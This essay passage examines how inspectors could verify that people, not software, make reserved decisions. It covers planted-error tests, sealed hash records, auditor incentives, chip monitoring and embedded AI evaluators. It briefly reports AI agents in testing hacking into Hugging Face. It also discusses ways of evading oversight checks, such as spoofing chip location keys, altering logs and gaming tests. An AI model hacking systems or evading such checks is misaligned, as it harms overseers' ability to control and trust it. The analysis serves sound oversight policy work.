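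Appeals reveal some errors without any work by the inspector. ProPublica later reported that members of Cigna's Medicare Advantage plans, private insurance within the public scheme for older Americans, appealed about one in five refusals to approve a treatment in advance. About 80 per cent of the appealed refusals were reversed, or about 16 per cent of all refusals. People with strong cases are presumably more likely to appeal, so the share of wrong refusals may be much lower among those that were not appealed. An inspector also learns little from appeals where hardly anyone makes them. Cigna estimated that only 5 per cent of people would appeal a denial from its quick system for small claims.

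### Errors that the inspector plants

The inspector can plant errors of her own instead of searching for the software's. In a planted-error test, she mixes cases with recommendations she knows are wrong into the reviewers' ordinary work and counts how many they catch. Suppose she plants 60 in a month and the reviewers catch 12. The catch rate is 20 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 12 to 32 per cent. She can be fairly sure that most errors get through, but she can't tell whether this bank is better or worse than another that caught 15.

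The result means little unless a careful reader could have found the errors. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) shows how to arrange this, although the reviewers it tested were language models. Each model had to check a restaurant recommendation against several requirements, such as good food and a low price. Each wrong recommendation broke exactly one requirement, and the customer reviews the model was given always included the review that revealed this, so no error was missed because information was missing. At the bank, the software might refuse the plumber for lack of income when the fourth page of her statements shows that she earns enough.

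The inspector must also count how often reviewers reject correct recommendations, since anyone who rejected everything would catch all 60 errors. She can subtract the percentage of correct recommendations rejected from the percentage of planted errors caught. The careless reviewer who rejects 2 per cent at random scores 2 − 2 = 0 and the careful one scores 100, so this test distinguishes two reviewers whom the override rate can't tell apart.

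It is less clear what result should count as a pass. *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025) expects future checks of the AI Act's oversight rules to range from simple checklists to tests of whether people detect and override wrong outputs, and warns that such tests take substantial expertise. Existing research offers inspectors few benchmarks because, as *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes, controlled studies mostly use artificial tasks and researchers have only begun to study how people oversee AI in real workplaces.

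An inspector could get round this by testing the same reviewers with and without a warning. *Known Good, Known Bad* (2026), a protocol for testing judgment in science, inserts one known error into a verified answer and compares neutral conditions with an announced audit. The bank's reviewers could get half the planted errors without warning and the other half after the inspector has told them to look for mistakes. If they catch 20 per cent without the warning and 70 per cent with it, they can check but usually don't. If the warning raises the rate only to 25 per cent, either the errors are too subtle or the reviewers don't know enough to find them, and telling them to be more diligent won't help.

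### Test images at airports

Airport security has used planted errors for a quarter of a century. In 2000 the American aviation authority was introducing Threat Image Projection, which adds fictional guns and other dangerous items to the X-ray images that baggage screeners see and records their responses (Route Fifty's *Is that a gun or just a security test?* (2000)). The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which now runs American checkpoints, says in *Covert Testing* that the system adds images of bombs and bomb parts at random to the X-rays of real carry-on bags. Screeners know that any bag may contain a test, but they don't know which bags do.

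The TSA had more trouble using the results than producing them. *Aviation Security*, a 2016 report by the Government Accountability Office, found that airports had submitted incomplete results every year from 2009 to 2014 and that the TSA had not analysed them nationally. When the TSA did, it concluded that the images kept screeners alert but provided little help in designing their training.

The TSA also sends role players through checkpoints with prohibited items. In 2015 it decided that earlier results from one such programme were unreliable and probably overstated the screeners' performance. It hired a contractor to run independent tests as a check. An agency looks better when its own staff pass, so it is sensible to have outsiders repeat some of the tests. In another review, the GAO observed 26 covert tests and found that the TSA had become better at running them, but its new process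 for fixing the weaknesses they revealed had not fully worked.

Showing a baggage screener a fictional gun is safer than planting an error in a bank's live loan applications. If the screener misses the gun, nothing happens, because the real bag is harmless. But a plumber doesn't get the loan for her van if a loan officer misses a wrong refusal that the inspector planted in her application. In a hospital, a planted error could injure a patient.

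The inspector can avoid this danger by inventing applicants, reusing closed cases, or stopping the letters before they leave the bank. But an invented applicant has no history with the credit agency and needs somebody to answer her phone, and an officer may remember a reused case. Stopping the letters requires somebody at the bank to know which cases are tests, and that person may warn the reviewers. After the test, the bank also has to remove the test cases from its statistics and from any data it uses to train the software.

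The ICO lists "mystery shopping" with deliberately misleading information as an option organisations may consider. A firm can easily arrange such a test on itself, but it also chooses how hard the errors are to spot.

A firm can defeat a planted-error test by recognising the test cases or by buying a second program to check the first. If the second program flags 50 of the 60 errors and the officer rejects whatever it flags, the bank reaches a catch rate of 83 per cent although nobody there has judged anything. Applicants may be happy with that arrangement, but it breaks a rule that people must decide. The inspector would also need the time test, which would show that the officer spent two seconds on each file.

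### Deciding without the recommendation

The inspector can also test the officers without the software. She gives them fifty closed files with the recommendations removed, and compares their decisions with an expert's. If they do badly, or need a whole morning for each file, the bank depends on its software, whatever its written policy. The ICO suggests that organisations keep the option of going back to manual processing if the system fails, and this test shows whether the bank's staff could do that work.

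Testing officers without the software measures a different ability from the planted-error test. In the model by Huang and colleagues, a worker's efficiency at a task is separate from their ability to spot the AI's errors. An officer with twenty years' experience may be able to assess any loan and still sign the software's refusals without reading them. A new colleague may notice that a payslip is missing without knowing what the right decision would be. A bad result without the software is more informative than a good one, because officers who can't decide a case themselves can hardly correct the software's decision.

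The fifty files should include difficult ones. Huang and colleagues cite research in which people relied more on AI advice for harder and less predictable tasks, even where the AI was less accurate. Officers who decide easy cases well without the software may be unable to decide the cases in which they rely on it most.

A variation of the test measures how much the software's recommendation affects decisions. The bank hides the recommendation in some live cases, chosen at random. Suppose officers make the same decision as the software in 99 per cent of cases when they see the recommendation and 80 per cent when they don't. Because the cases were chosen at random, the difference must come from seeing the recommendation, apart from sampling error, so seeing it changed the decision in at least 19 of every 100 cases. With 200 files in the hidden group, the 80 per cent figure has a margin of error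 of five or six points.

Hiding the score from officers could resolve the difficulty that the SCHUFA ruling leaves for inspectors. If officers who refuse 98 of every 100 applicants with low scores are judging the files themselves, they should refuse about as many when they can't see the score. If they refuse only 70, many of the refusals depended on the score.

This test doesn't require anyone to plant an error, but some applicants get a decision made without the software, which may be worse than one made with it. A large difference between decisions made with and without the software is not necessarily a fault, because a sensible officer gives some weight to a score that has been right in the past. Legislators would have to decide how much weight is too much.

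*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends a permanent version, in which reviewers must record their own judgment before they see the recommendation. The bank would then have results from every case, but it would lose much of the time it bought the software to save. Officers could also type "refuse" every time and wait for the software's answer. But a single test may soon be out of date. According to the same paper, Stevenson found in 2018 that judges in Kentucky at first adjusted to a risk assessment tool's recommendations and then gradually returned to their earlier practice.

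A bank could pass the unaided test by sending its three best officers, or by letting weaker ones consult a chatbot on their phones. The inspector should choose the officers at random from those who signed decisions in the previous month, and stay in the room during the test.

### Sealed records

A catch rate describes a group of reviewers over a month, so it doesn't show a rejected applicant what happened in her own case. Under draft guidance from Britain's ICO, as the law firm Burges Salmon summarises it, a person must consider the relevant data for every decision and be able to change the decision before it takes effect. Evidence about a single past decision has to come from a record, which the firm may have altered since.

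Gubrud and Altmann (2013) addressed the same problem for weapons in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, written for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control. Their proposed treaty would ban weapons that choose and attack targets by themselves but allow weapons that a person controls remotely. The same aircraft might be able to operate either way, and the change could be as simple as flipping a switch in the software. They considered it virtually impossible to verify that the software contains no such switch, and far too intrusive to try. Instead, they proposed checking after a particular attack whether a person had ordered it.

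For every attack, the state would keep a record of what the operator saw, the commands the console received, and codes identifying the operator and the responsible commander. The record could include video of the operator's hands on the controls. A device at the console would calculate a hash, a short code derived from the whole record, and store it with the time of the command. Changing a single bit of the record produces a different hash, and nobody can reconstruct the record from the hash. Gubrud and Altmann call the device a "glass box" because everyone would know how its hardware and software work.

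International inspectors would visit periodically to collect the hashes and check the devices, while the records stayed with the state. If an attack later looked suspicious, the inspectors could ask for its record and recalculate the hash. A match would show that nobody had altered the record since the attack. A second glass box on the weapon would record when the weapon fired. The order from the console has to come before the shot, so inspectors could detect a weapon that fired first or without any order.

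A bank could use the same method without showing anyone its customers' files. Every night it would send the authority one hash for each decision. If the plumber complained six months later, an inspector could ask for her record and check it against the hash. If the bank had since changed "file open for four seconds" to "four minutes", the two would no longer match. A counter in the system that sends the letters would do the same job as the box on the weapon. If the bank sent 10,000 letters but only 9,400 hashes, it would have to explain the other 600 letters.

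Records of loan decisions can be short and predictable, so someone with a list of hashes could hash every plausible record for the plumber and see which one matched. To prevent this, the bank would need to add a long random number to each record before hashing it.

This would stop an employer from altering records before an inspection, but not from entering false information in the first place. Gubrud and Altmann admit that it is hard to prove that a command came from a particular person. An officer can lend a colleague his password, and a program can click a button. Gubrud and Altmann describe their design as initial thinking, and in *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?* they combine it with routine on-site inspections and national intelligence.

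Even a perfect record proves only that a person acted. Gubrud and Altmann want the commander to have enough information to distinguish soldiers from civilians without relying on the machine's assessment, but a video of hands on a console cannot show whether the commander used that information. If Cigna had sealed its records in 2022, they would have proved that its doctors signed 300,000 denials and when they signed them. Sealed records are therefore most useful as reliable data for the time test and the override rate.

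### Who chooses the auditor

Few inspectorates have staff who can run these tests. Private auditors could run them instead, but a bank that chose and paid its own auditor could look for one who planted errors that were easy to spot. In Karachi and New York, too, the auditors' customers were often the firms under examination or their suppliers.

In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested whether a different arrangement produces more honest reports in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there had to hire an auditor each year to measure their pollution. They paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, but taking the measurements properly cost around 40,000 at a textile plant, so some auditors presumably didn't take them all.

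The experiment covered 473 plants. About half, chosen at random, continued as before. For the other half, the researchers changed several things at once:

- they assigned an auditor to each plant at random;
- they paid the auditors a fixed 45,000 rupees from a central fund;
- they had engineering colleges repeat a random 20 per cent of the readings, on unannounced visits and usually within a couple of weeks;
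- in the second year, they paid auditors more if their readings were close to those of the colleges.

The accuracy payments ranged from 35,000 rupees for the least accurate quarter of the auditors to 52,500 for the most accurate half, with the average still at 45,000.

Under the old system, 29 per cent of the auditors' readings falsely showed that the plant met the standard. Many of the reported values lay just below the limit, where they were unlikely to attract attention. Under the new system, false reports of compliance were 80 per cent less common, a fall of 23 percentage points. Audit firms that worked under both systems in the same year reported more truthfully under the new one, so the difference can't be explained by more honest auditors having joined the new system.

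The factories also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations relative to the plants under the old system, with most of the drop at the plants that had polluted most. Duflo and colleagues point out that the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for large violations, so those plants had the most to fear from an honest report.

The experiment introduced all the changes together, so it doesn't show which mattered most. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another. Repeated measurements do little if the plant can still choose a lenient auditor next year, and a higher fee does little if nobody checks the work. The researchers have some evidence that the accuracy payments helped by themselves, but it doesn't come from the random assignment.

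Auditors of AI delegation would be harder to check than auditors of chimney emissions. A chimney emits roughly the same smoke ten days later, so two competent people with the same instrument should get similar readings. A second auditor at the bank would have to plant new errors, and the reviewers might be more alert after the first test. With 60 errors in each test, two honest auditors could get catch rates of 20 and 30 per cent by chance. Only large differences, or results from many banks per auditor, would show that an auditor was being lenient with customers.

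### What the tests cost employees

Nearly everything that helps an inspector see whether people decide also helps an employer monitor them. Cigna already had the figures an inspector would have wanted. According to ProPublica, it sent its medical directors a monthly scorecard showing how quickly they had cleared these cases. Any bank could use a log required by law for inspections to measure its employees' speed in the same way. A rule meant to protect human judgment would then subject more employees to algorithmic management.

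Recording reviewers' decisions this closely could also make their judgment worse. An officer who knows that his manager can see every override, with the reason and the time it took, may find it safer to agree with the software. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* therefore says that overriding must not harm a reviewer's career where the employer measures throughput. The ICO asks organisations to log even the considerations behind a reviewer's final decision, and to give reviewers a manageable caseload. The manageable caseload may partly excuse the intrusive logging, because a reviewer with enough time has less to fear from a record of how he used it.

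Sealed records don't solve this problem, because they keep customers' files from the authority but leave the employer with the complete record, including any video of the employee's hands. Planted errors also deceive the officer, who spends part of his day on people who don't exist. Telling staff that tests happen, but not when, removes some of the unfairness, and airport screeners have long worked this way.

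The inspector rarely needs to identify individual officers, because results for a whole department can show whether people still make the bank's decisions. Results for individuals would usually be too imprecise. If twelve officers share the 60 planted errors, each gets five. An officer who catches one of them has a catch rate of 20 per cent, like the department in the example, but the 95 per cent interval runs from about 4 to 62 per cent. A bank that dismissed him on that evidence might be dismissing one of its better reviewers. To measure each officer as precisely as the department, the inspector would have to plant 60 errors in each officer's files, or 720 in total.

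## What an inspectorate and an international agreement on AI delegation would need

An inspector needs a legal right to plant errors in a bank's loan files or to ask its officers to decide cases without their software. She also needs a rule that reserves some decisions for people, because without one the bank could legally delegate any decision. Convention No. 81 is a good checklist of what else she needs. It doesn't mention software, but most of its articles have an obvious counterpart for AI delegation.

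### The convention as a checklist

In the table, "in part" means that a law covers only some decisions or some places, or has not yet taken effect.

| Convention No. 81 | Counterpart for AI delegation | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal provisions to enforce (Art. 2) | A list of decisions reserved for people | Exists in part: Article 22 of the GDPR; platform workers' accounts in the EU; dismissals and discipline in California from July 2027 |
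| An authority settles doubtful cases of coverage (Art. 26) | An authority, not the firm, settles whether the rule covers a system | Exists in part: EU authorities will be able to dispute a supplier's view; missing in New York City |
| Registers that the law requires (Art. 12) | Decision records kept for a fixed time | Exists in part: six months under the EU's AI Act, for employment software from December 2027; sealed copies are only a proposal |
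| Entry without notice and private interviews (Art. 12) | Unannounced access to systems and staff | Exists in part: data protection authorities in the EU; union officials in New South Wales, with notice, once the power starts |
| Technical experts (Art. 9) | Specialists in software and in testing human review | Exists in part: the law allows them, but few inspectorates have them |
| Secrecy about what inspectors see (Art. 15) | The same duty for anyone who sees models, logs or customers' files | Exists |
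| Confidential complaints (Art. 15) | Confidential reports, including from staff who took part | Exists in part: the EU protects staff who report, but not from liability for their own part |
| Penalties for obstruction (Art. 18) | Penalties for refusing access or deleting records | Exists in part: the GDPR |
| Published statistics (Arts. 20 and 21) | Yearly figures on systems, inspections, violations and test results | Missing |

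Lawmakers have reserved decisions for people piecemeal, and unions and employers could reserve more through collective agreements. Under Article 27 of the ILO convention, the rules that inspectors enforce include these agreements if national law gives them the force of law and lets inspectors enforce them. In countries where it does, a union could negotiate a clause requiring a manager to decide every dismissal, and inspectors could check compliance as they would for a clause on overtime.

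Such a clause would not help the plumber who wants a loan for her van, because labour inspectors oversee working conditions and she isn't the bank's employee. Another authority, perhaps the data protection regulator or the banking supervisor, would have to inspect decisions about loans, benefits or school places. Article 5 already requires states to promote cooperation between labour inspectors and other government services.

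Somebody also has to decide which systems a rule covers. In New York City, employers decide whether the law covers their hiring tools. Convention No. 81 leaves doubtful cases to the competent authority, so a firm can't avoid an inspection by declaring that its workshop isn't a workplace. If the same rule applied to software, an employer who thought the law didn't cover its hiring tool would have to persuade an official.

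Data protection law goes further on access than most labour law. Article 58 of the GDPR gives national authorities access to a firm's premises and data-processing equipment, subject to national procedure, but it doesn't mention surprise visits or interviews with staff. An inspector who can examine a bank's equipment but can't question the loan officer in private loses that officer's testimony. She would also need an account on the bank's own system to read the logs, a requirement nobody had reason to consider in 1947.

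A bank asked for its logs may have an incentive to lose them. The GDPR addresses this rather well by setting the same maximum fine for refusing an authority access as for breaking Article 22. In both cases, the maximum is 20 million euros or 4 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The largest gap is in published statistics. Labour inspectorates must publish their annual report within twelve months of the year's end and send the ILO a copy within three months of publication. An equivalent report on AI delegation would include the number of organisations that use software for reserved decisions, the number of those that inspectors examined, and what they found. The inspectorate would have to report results from randomly chosen organisations separately, or its figures would have the same flaw as the Greek ones. It could also publish catch rates from planted-error tests, so that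 the public could see how often human reviewers catch errors. Labour reports have never included a comparable measure for hidden violations.

All this would require more staff, because Article 3 forbids states to give inspectors further duties that interfere with their main ones, and testing a bank's reviewers is slow. An Argentine labour inspector makes about thirty visits a month, so a planted-error test that occupied one inspector for a month would replace about thirty visits to workshops and building sites. A country that added AI delegation to its labour inspectors' tasks without hiring more inspectors would probably detect fewer safety hazards, such as unguarded saws.

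### Why one government may not trust another's inspectors

Suppose two neighbouring countries agree that a person must decide every loan application. Each passes the law and sets up an inspectorate with all the powers in the table. The expected penalty for a bank that breaks the law is still q × d × F, and the bank's own government controls all three terms because it pays for the visits, trains the inspectors and sets the penalties.

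A government that wants its banks to undercut foreign ones can therefore weaken enforcement without repealing anything. It can leave inspector posts unfilled, send inspectors to the most careful banks, or let every violation end with a warning. ILO supervisors would still find no fault with the statute. The neighbouring government couldn't easily prove bad faith, because incompetence looks much the same. For example, New York City's consumer department missed possible violations that state auditors noticed, and nobody suggests it was trying to give the city's employers a competitive advantage.

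Governments also use AI. A tax office may let software choose whom to audit, a ministry rank asylum claims, and an army pick targets. An inspector checking these uses would be checking her own employer. Labour law has largely avoided this conflict by letting states exclude the police and armed forces. An agreement on AI delegation with the same exclusions would not cover the decisions that other countries fear most.

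States also need to know that their partners won't leave the agreement as soon as it becomes inconvenient. Convention No. 81 lets a state withdraw only during one year in every ten, and the withdrawal takes effect a year later. The convention came into force in April 1950, so the next withdrawal period begins in April 2030. A similar clause in an AI agreement would give competitors long warning of a withdrawal. But governments may well hesitate to bind themselves for ten years on a technology that changes every few months.

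### What monitoring gives away

The obvious remedy is to let in foreign or international inspectors, but this can threaten the inspected state's security, a risk that labour inspection hardly carries. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman (2020), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that states seldom agree to limit arms because monitoring must reveal enough to prove compliance without revealing so much that it endangers the monitored state.

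To be sure that a country has no more missiles than a treaty allows, a rival has to see every site, and then it knows where to aim. If the rival needs more access than the country can safely give, they won't agree, although both would save money by having fewer missiles. Coe and Vaynman find this problem in three very different settings: Iraq's weapons programmes after the Gulf War, competition between the great powers in the interwar years, and the Cold War.

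An inspection of AI delegation would expose more for some decisions than for others. At a bank, foreign inspectors might see customers' accounts and the bank's scoring rules. A leak would do mostly commercial damage, which the bank can limit by handing over hashes and only a few complete records.

The same check exposes far more in an army. To judge whether a commander could tell soldiers from civilians without the machine's assessment, an inspector has to see the image the commander saw, which shows how well the army's sensors work. A rival could use a log of how long the commander took to decide to work out how quickly it would have to act to be faster. Sealing the records helps only somewhat, because the army is likely to be least willing to show the records of the attacks that other states question.

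States are not yet arguing about such records because they have not agreed on a rule. A review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers, ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026. According to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), the participating states gave a group of government experts two years to develop an instrument on autonomous weapons and to recommend whether it should be legally binding. The UN Secretary-General had wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026.

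Support for an international agreement on autonomous weapons is broad. The International Committee of the Red Cross pointed out that 163 states had called for negotiations in a UN resolution in October. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that about 100 countries at the Geneva talks wanted binding rules fairly soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the approach. The 128 parties to the treaty under which the talks are held decide by consensus, so a single country can block a decision. Some delegations objected even to the word "negotiate", and Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that the conference settled on "develop".

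The experts had already agreed on elements of a possible instrument before the conference. But a rule that people must control attacks would be hard to check from outside. News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) notes that public information doesn't always show how far people were involved in a particular attack. The countries that opposed binding rules include some of the strongest military powers, and the secrecy trade-off is presumably worst for them.

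### Watching the chips

Some researchers want to monitor the specialised chips that run large AI models instead of reading anybody's files. These chips are expensive, few companies make them, and a big data centre is hard to hide.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) covers three goals: locating the chips, checking that known chips aren't training a very large model, and checking that a test of a model's abilities was run on the right model. It assumes that governments strongly want an agreement and that the cheaters are well-funded states.

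For the first goal, inspectors could visit data centres now, count the chips and install cameras so that nobody can remove any unnoticed. Later, a server might check a chip's location remotely by sending it a message and timing the reply. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip whose reply arrives after two milliseconds can't be more than 300 kilometres from the server. The chip signs its reply with a secret key. If somebody extracts the key, a device elsewhere can answer in the chip's place, and better protection against this still has to be invented.

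Scher and Thiergart suggest ruling out a secret training run by accounting for the chips' time. Suppose a data centre has 10,000 chips, or 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If inspectors can confirm what the chips did for 6.9 million of those hours, 300,000 remain unaccounted for. At that monthly rate, a forbidden training run that needed 5 million chip-hours would take more than sixteen months to hide. Inspectors can confirm the declared work by rerunning parts of it, but they need to do this on a computer that both sides trust.

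By the same arithmetic, this method is nearly useless against AI delegation. If a loan decision takes a chip ten seconds, the 300,000 unexplained hours are enough for 108 million decisions, while the bank in the earlier examples makes 10,000 a month. Scher and Thiergart also discuss limiting the connections between groups of chips, so that the chips can still answer requests but can't efficiently train a large model together. That limit would still allow the kind of use that replaces a loan officer.

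Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, have a similar focus. Their working paper deals with thousands of high-end chips running for several months, and deliberately leaves smaller uses alone. A state would have to show that the uses it declares follow the rules, and that it has no undeclared ones. Baker and colleagues describe six "layers" of checks, each of which could in principle verify compliance without the others:

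- security features built into the chips, which would record what the chips do;
- devices that intercept the data passing between chips;
- sensors that measure, for example, how much power a data centre uses, so that inspectors can compare it with the declared work;
- programmes for whistleblowers;
- interviews with staff;
- the work of national intelligence agencies.

The chip features could eventually leave the smallest margin of error, but they pose unsolved technical problems, and states may have to replace chips that aren't secure enough. Some of the separate devices could be added to existing chips. Baker and colleagues think a determined state could probably get around all the technical layers until research advances considerably. Whistleblowing and interviews need no new technology, but their success depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal or good at lying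 they are.

For a limit on AI delegation, the methods differ mainly in how close they get to the person who is supposed to decide.

| Method | What it can reveal | Can it show whether a person decided? |
|---|---|---|
| Counting chips, cameras, location checks | How much computing capacity there is, and where | No |
| Power meters and similar sensors | Roughly how hard the chips worked | No |
| Records made by chips, intercepted data, repeated work | Which models ran, and on what data | No, only what the software did |
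| Interviews | What staff do with the software's answers | Yes, if they tell the truth |
| Whistleblowers | Practices that managers hide | Yes, if somebody comes forward |
| Intelligence agencies | Potentially any of these | Sometimes, but other states may not be able to check the evidence |

Only people, or spies who listen to them, can reveal how an organisation uses its software's answers. Scher and Thiergart also expect interviews and whistleblower programmes to work for an unusually wide range of claims. They add that more access can often substitute for technology that doesn't exist yet, and this seems even truer for a bank than for a data centre. An inspector in a bank branch who has the right to read logs and question officers needs no special chips. Chip monitoring could still help her by revealing an unregistered government data centre, so she would know to ask about it.

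### Outsiders inside AI companies

AI developers have started to give outsiders access that no law requires. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was testing AI agents in July 2026 when they hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In September, Anthropic pledged to admit "embedded evaluators", outside researchers who would work inside the company with access comparable to an employee's. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, promised the same.

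These evaluators assess the safety of AI models, but they need much the same access as inspectors checking whether employees still make a company's decisions. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model is not enough, partly because many risks depend on a company's procedures as much as on the model. Similarly, testing the bank's loan software in a laboratory would not show whether the officers read the files.

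On 29 September executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed an accord at the White House. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), they pledged to monitor what their systems can do and whether those systems follow human intentions, and to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator. The accord is voluntary and carries no fine, so the only punishment for breaking it (F in Becker's terms) is embarrassment.

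The secrecy trade-off arose as soon as the companies had to settle the details. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews, a fight over what gets made public* reports, citing two people familiar with the talks, that in early October Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that evaluators would carry secrets to rivals. One idea under discussion was to have the company's own employees watch the evaluators.

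Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic told Reuters that familiar evaluators would control their methods, conclusions and publications, though it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it wanted only to remove confidential information, not to approve whole reports, and that evaluators could say when it had removed a lot.

Anthropic chose Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Anthropic will pay for the work, and that Anthropic and Accenture have run a joint business group since announcing a partnership in December 2025. Convention No. 81 would bar a labour inspector with such a connection. Anthropic is also discussing trials with non-profit evaluators, which would use their own money.

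OpenAI announced its first four assessors on 16 November: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes rules on conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. Six people from Apollo will work inside OpenAI for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). METR will examine the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, and can set its own priorities within the terms agreed with OpenAI.

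The assessors still have less access than an employee. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Apollo's team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee the company hasn't approved in advance. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, said that none of the assessors can read employees' internal messages to one another. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for such assessments exist yet, and that it expects its relationships with assessors to deepen.

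In the furniture workshop, the equivalent would be an employer who chose which workers the inspector could interview. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that in many cases OpenAI can also approve each member of the assessors' teams. (The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI, so it is not a neutral observer either.)

Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. It may tell the public if OpenAI refuses, and it may explain how removed passages limit its conclusions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the programme and the choice of assessors but concludes that the programme does not fulfil Altman's promise. He thinks it plausibly fulfils the White House accord, which was much weaker.

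Whether employees speak freely matters more than any of these terms. That autumn OpenAI dismissed three employees who had worked on safety, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). One wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak, which OpenAI disputes. An outsider can't tell who is right, but employees who believed that talking to evaluators could get them fired would keep quiet even if they were mistaken. A labour inspector can at least promise never to tell the employer who complained.

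Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, has made a sensible argument for some of the secrecy. He defended the redactions in METR's autumn assessment by saying that helping other developers go faster would add to the danger METR was warning about. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes him as accepting that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. This is Coe and Vaynman's trade-off inside a single country, and a public official bound to secrecy would ease it here too.

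Generous access can produce more material than people can read. Three outside researchers investigated the Hugging Face attack and spent a total of six days on site. Mother Jones reports that they had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. An inspectorate that received every bank's decision log each night would also be tempted to delegate its analysis to AI, and somebody would then have to test whether its inspectors were still making the decisions.

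Illinois will require annual audits of AI developers from 2028, so developers won't be able to refuse them. But the requirement alone doesn't solve the problem seen in Gujarat, where factories chose and paid their own auditors. The Illinois audits will be more useful if someone other than the developer selects the auditor, or at least repeats a sample of the auditor's work.

### Whether partial verification is enough

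Even combined, these methods would miss some bank officers who sign without reading. An agreement about ordinary commercial decisions may not need to catch them all. Each country mainly wants to know whether the other tolerates violations on a large scale, and a modest sample can show that.

Suppose an international body may inspect 200 randomly chosen firms a year in each country, and its inspectors find only one violation in five. In a country that enforces the rule, 5 per cent of firms break it, and the inspectors can expect to find

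200 × 0.05 × 0.2 = 2

violations. In a country whose government looks the other way, 30 per cent of firms break the rule, and the expected number is 12. Chance will seldom make one country look like the other, although the inspectors miss most of what is there. They would also learn this without judging any single firm with certainty, which makes it easier to keep firms' names out of the dispute.

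Several weak checks can also add up to a strong one. If each of the six layers that Baker and colleagues describe had a 30 per cent chance of revealing a violation, and they failed independently, the chance that at least one would reveal it is 1 − 0.7⁶, or about 88 per cent. Only the three layers that rely on people and intelligence are much use for a limit on delegation. Together they would have about a 66 per cent chance of revealing a violation, which might still be enough to deter a government.

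Inspectors also have more time to detect delegation when the gains from it build slowly. A bank that replaces its loan officers with software gains a little every month, so if inspectors discover this after two years, its competitors have lost some business that they can win back. Labour law has always operated with such delays and without international inspectors, and the random inspections in California still reduced injuries.

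The first objection to partial verification is that these sums rest on assumptions that may not hold. The 200 firms come from a list, and a government that wanted to cheat could move the delegated decisions to places that aren't on it, such as a supplier abroad or a ministry with a security exemption. The six layers may also fail together. If employees believe they will lose their jobs for talking to outsiders, the interviews and the whistleblower programme both stop working at once, and the 66 per cent falls to the 30 per cent that intelligence agencies manage alone.

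A partial check can also do harm by reassuring people, as the certificate in Karachi did. If inspectors confirmed every year that a country's banks obey the rule, its partners might stop asking about its tax office.

These objections seem manageable for banks and employers, where a suspicious state can ask for more inspections or suspend the agreement, and loses little while it waits. They are much stronger for weapons. An army could have a person approve every target for ten years of peace, pass every inspection, and then remove that approval step by changing one setting on the first night of a war. The inspectors' earlier reports would all have been accurate, but the army's opponent might have only hours to discover the change.
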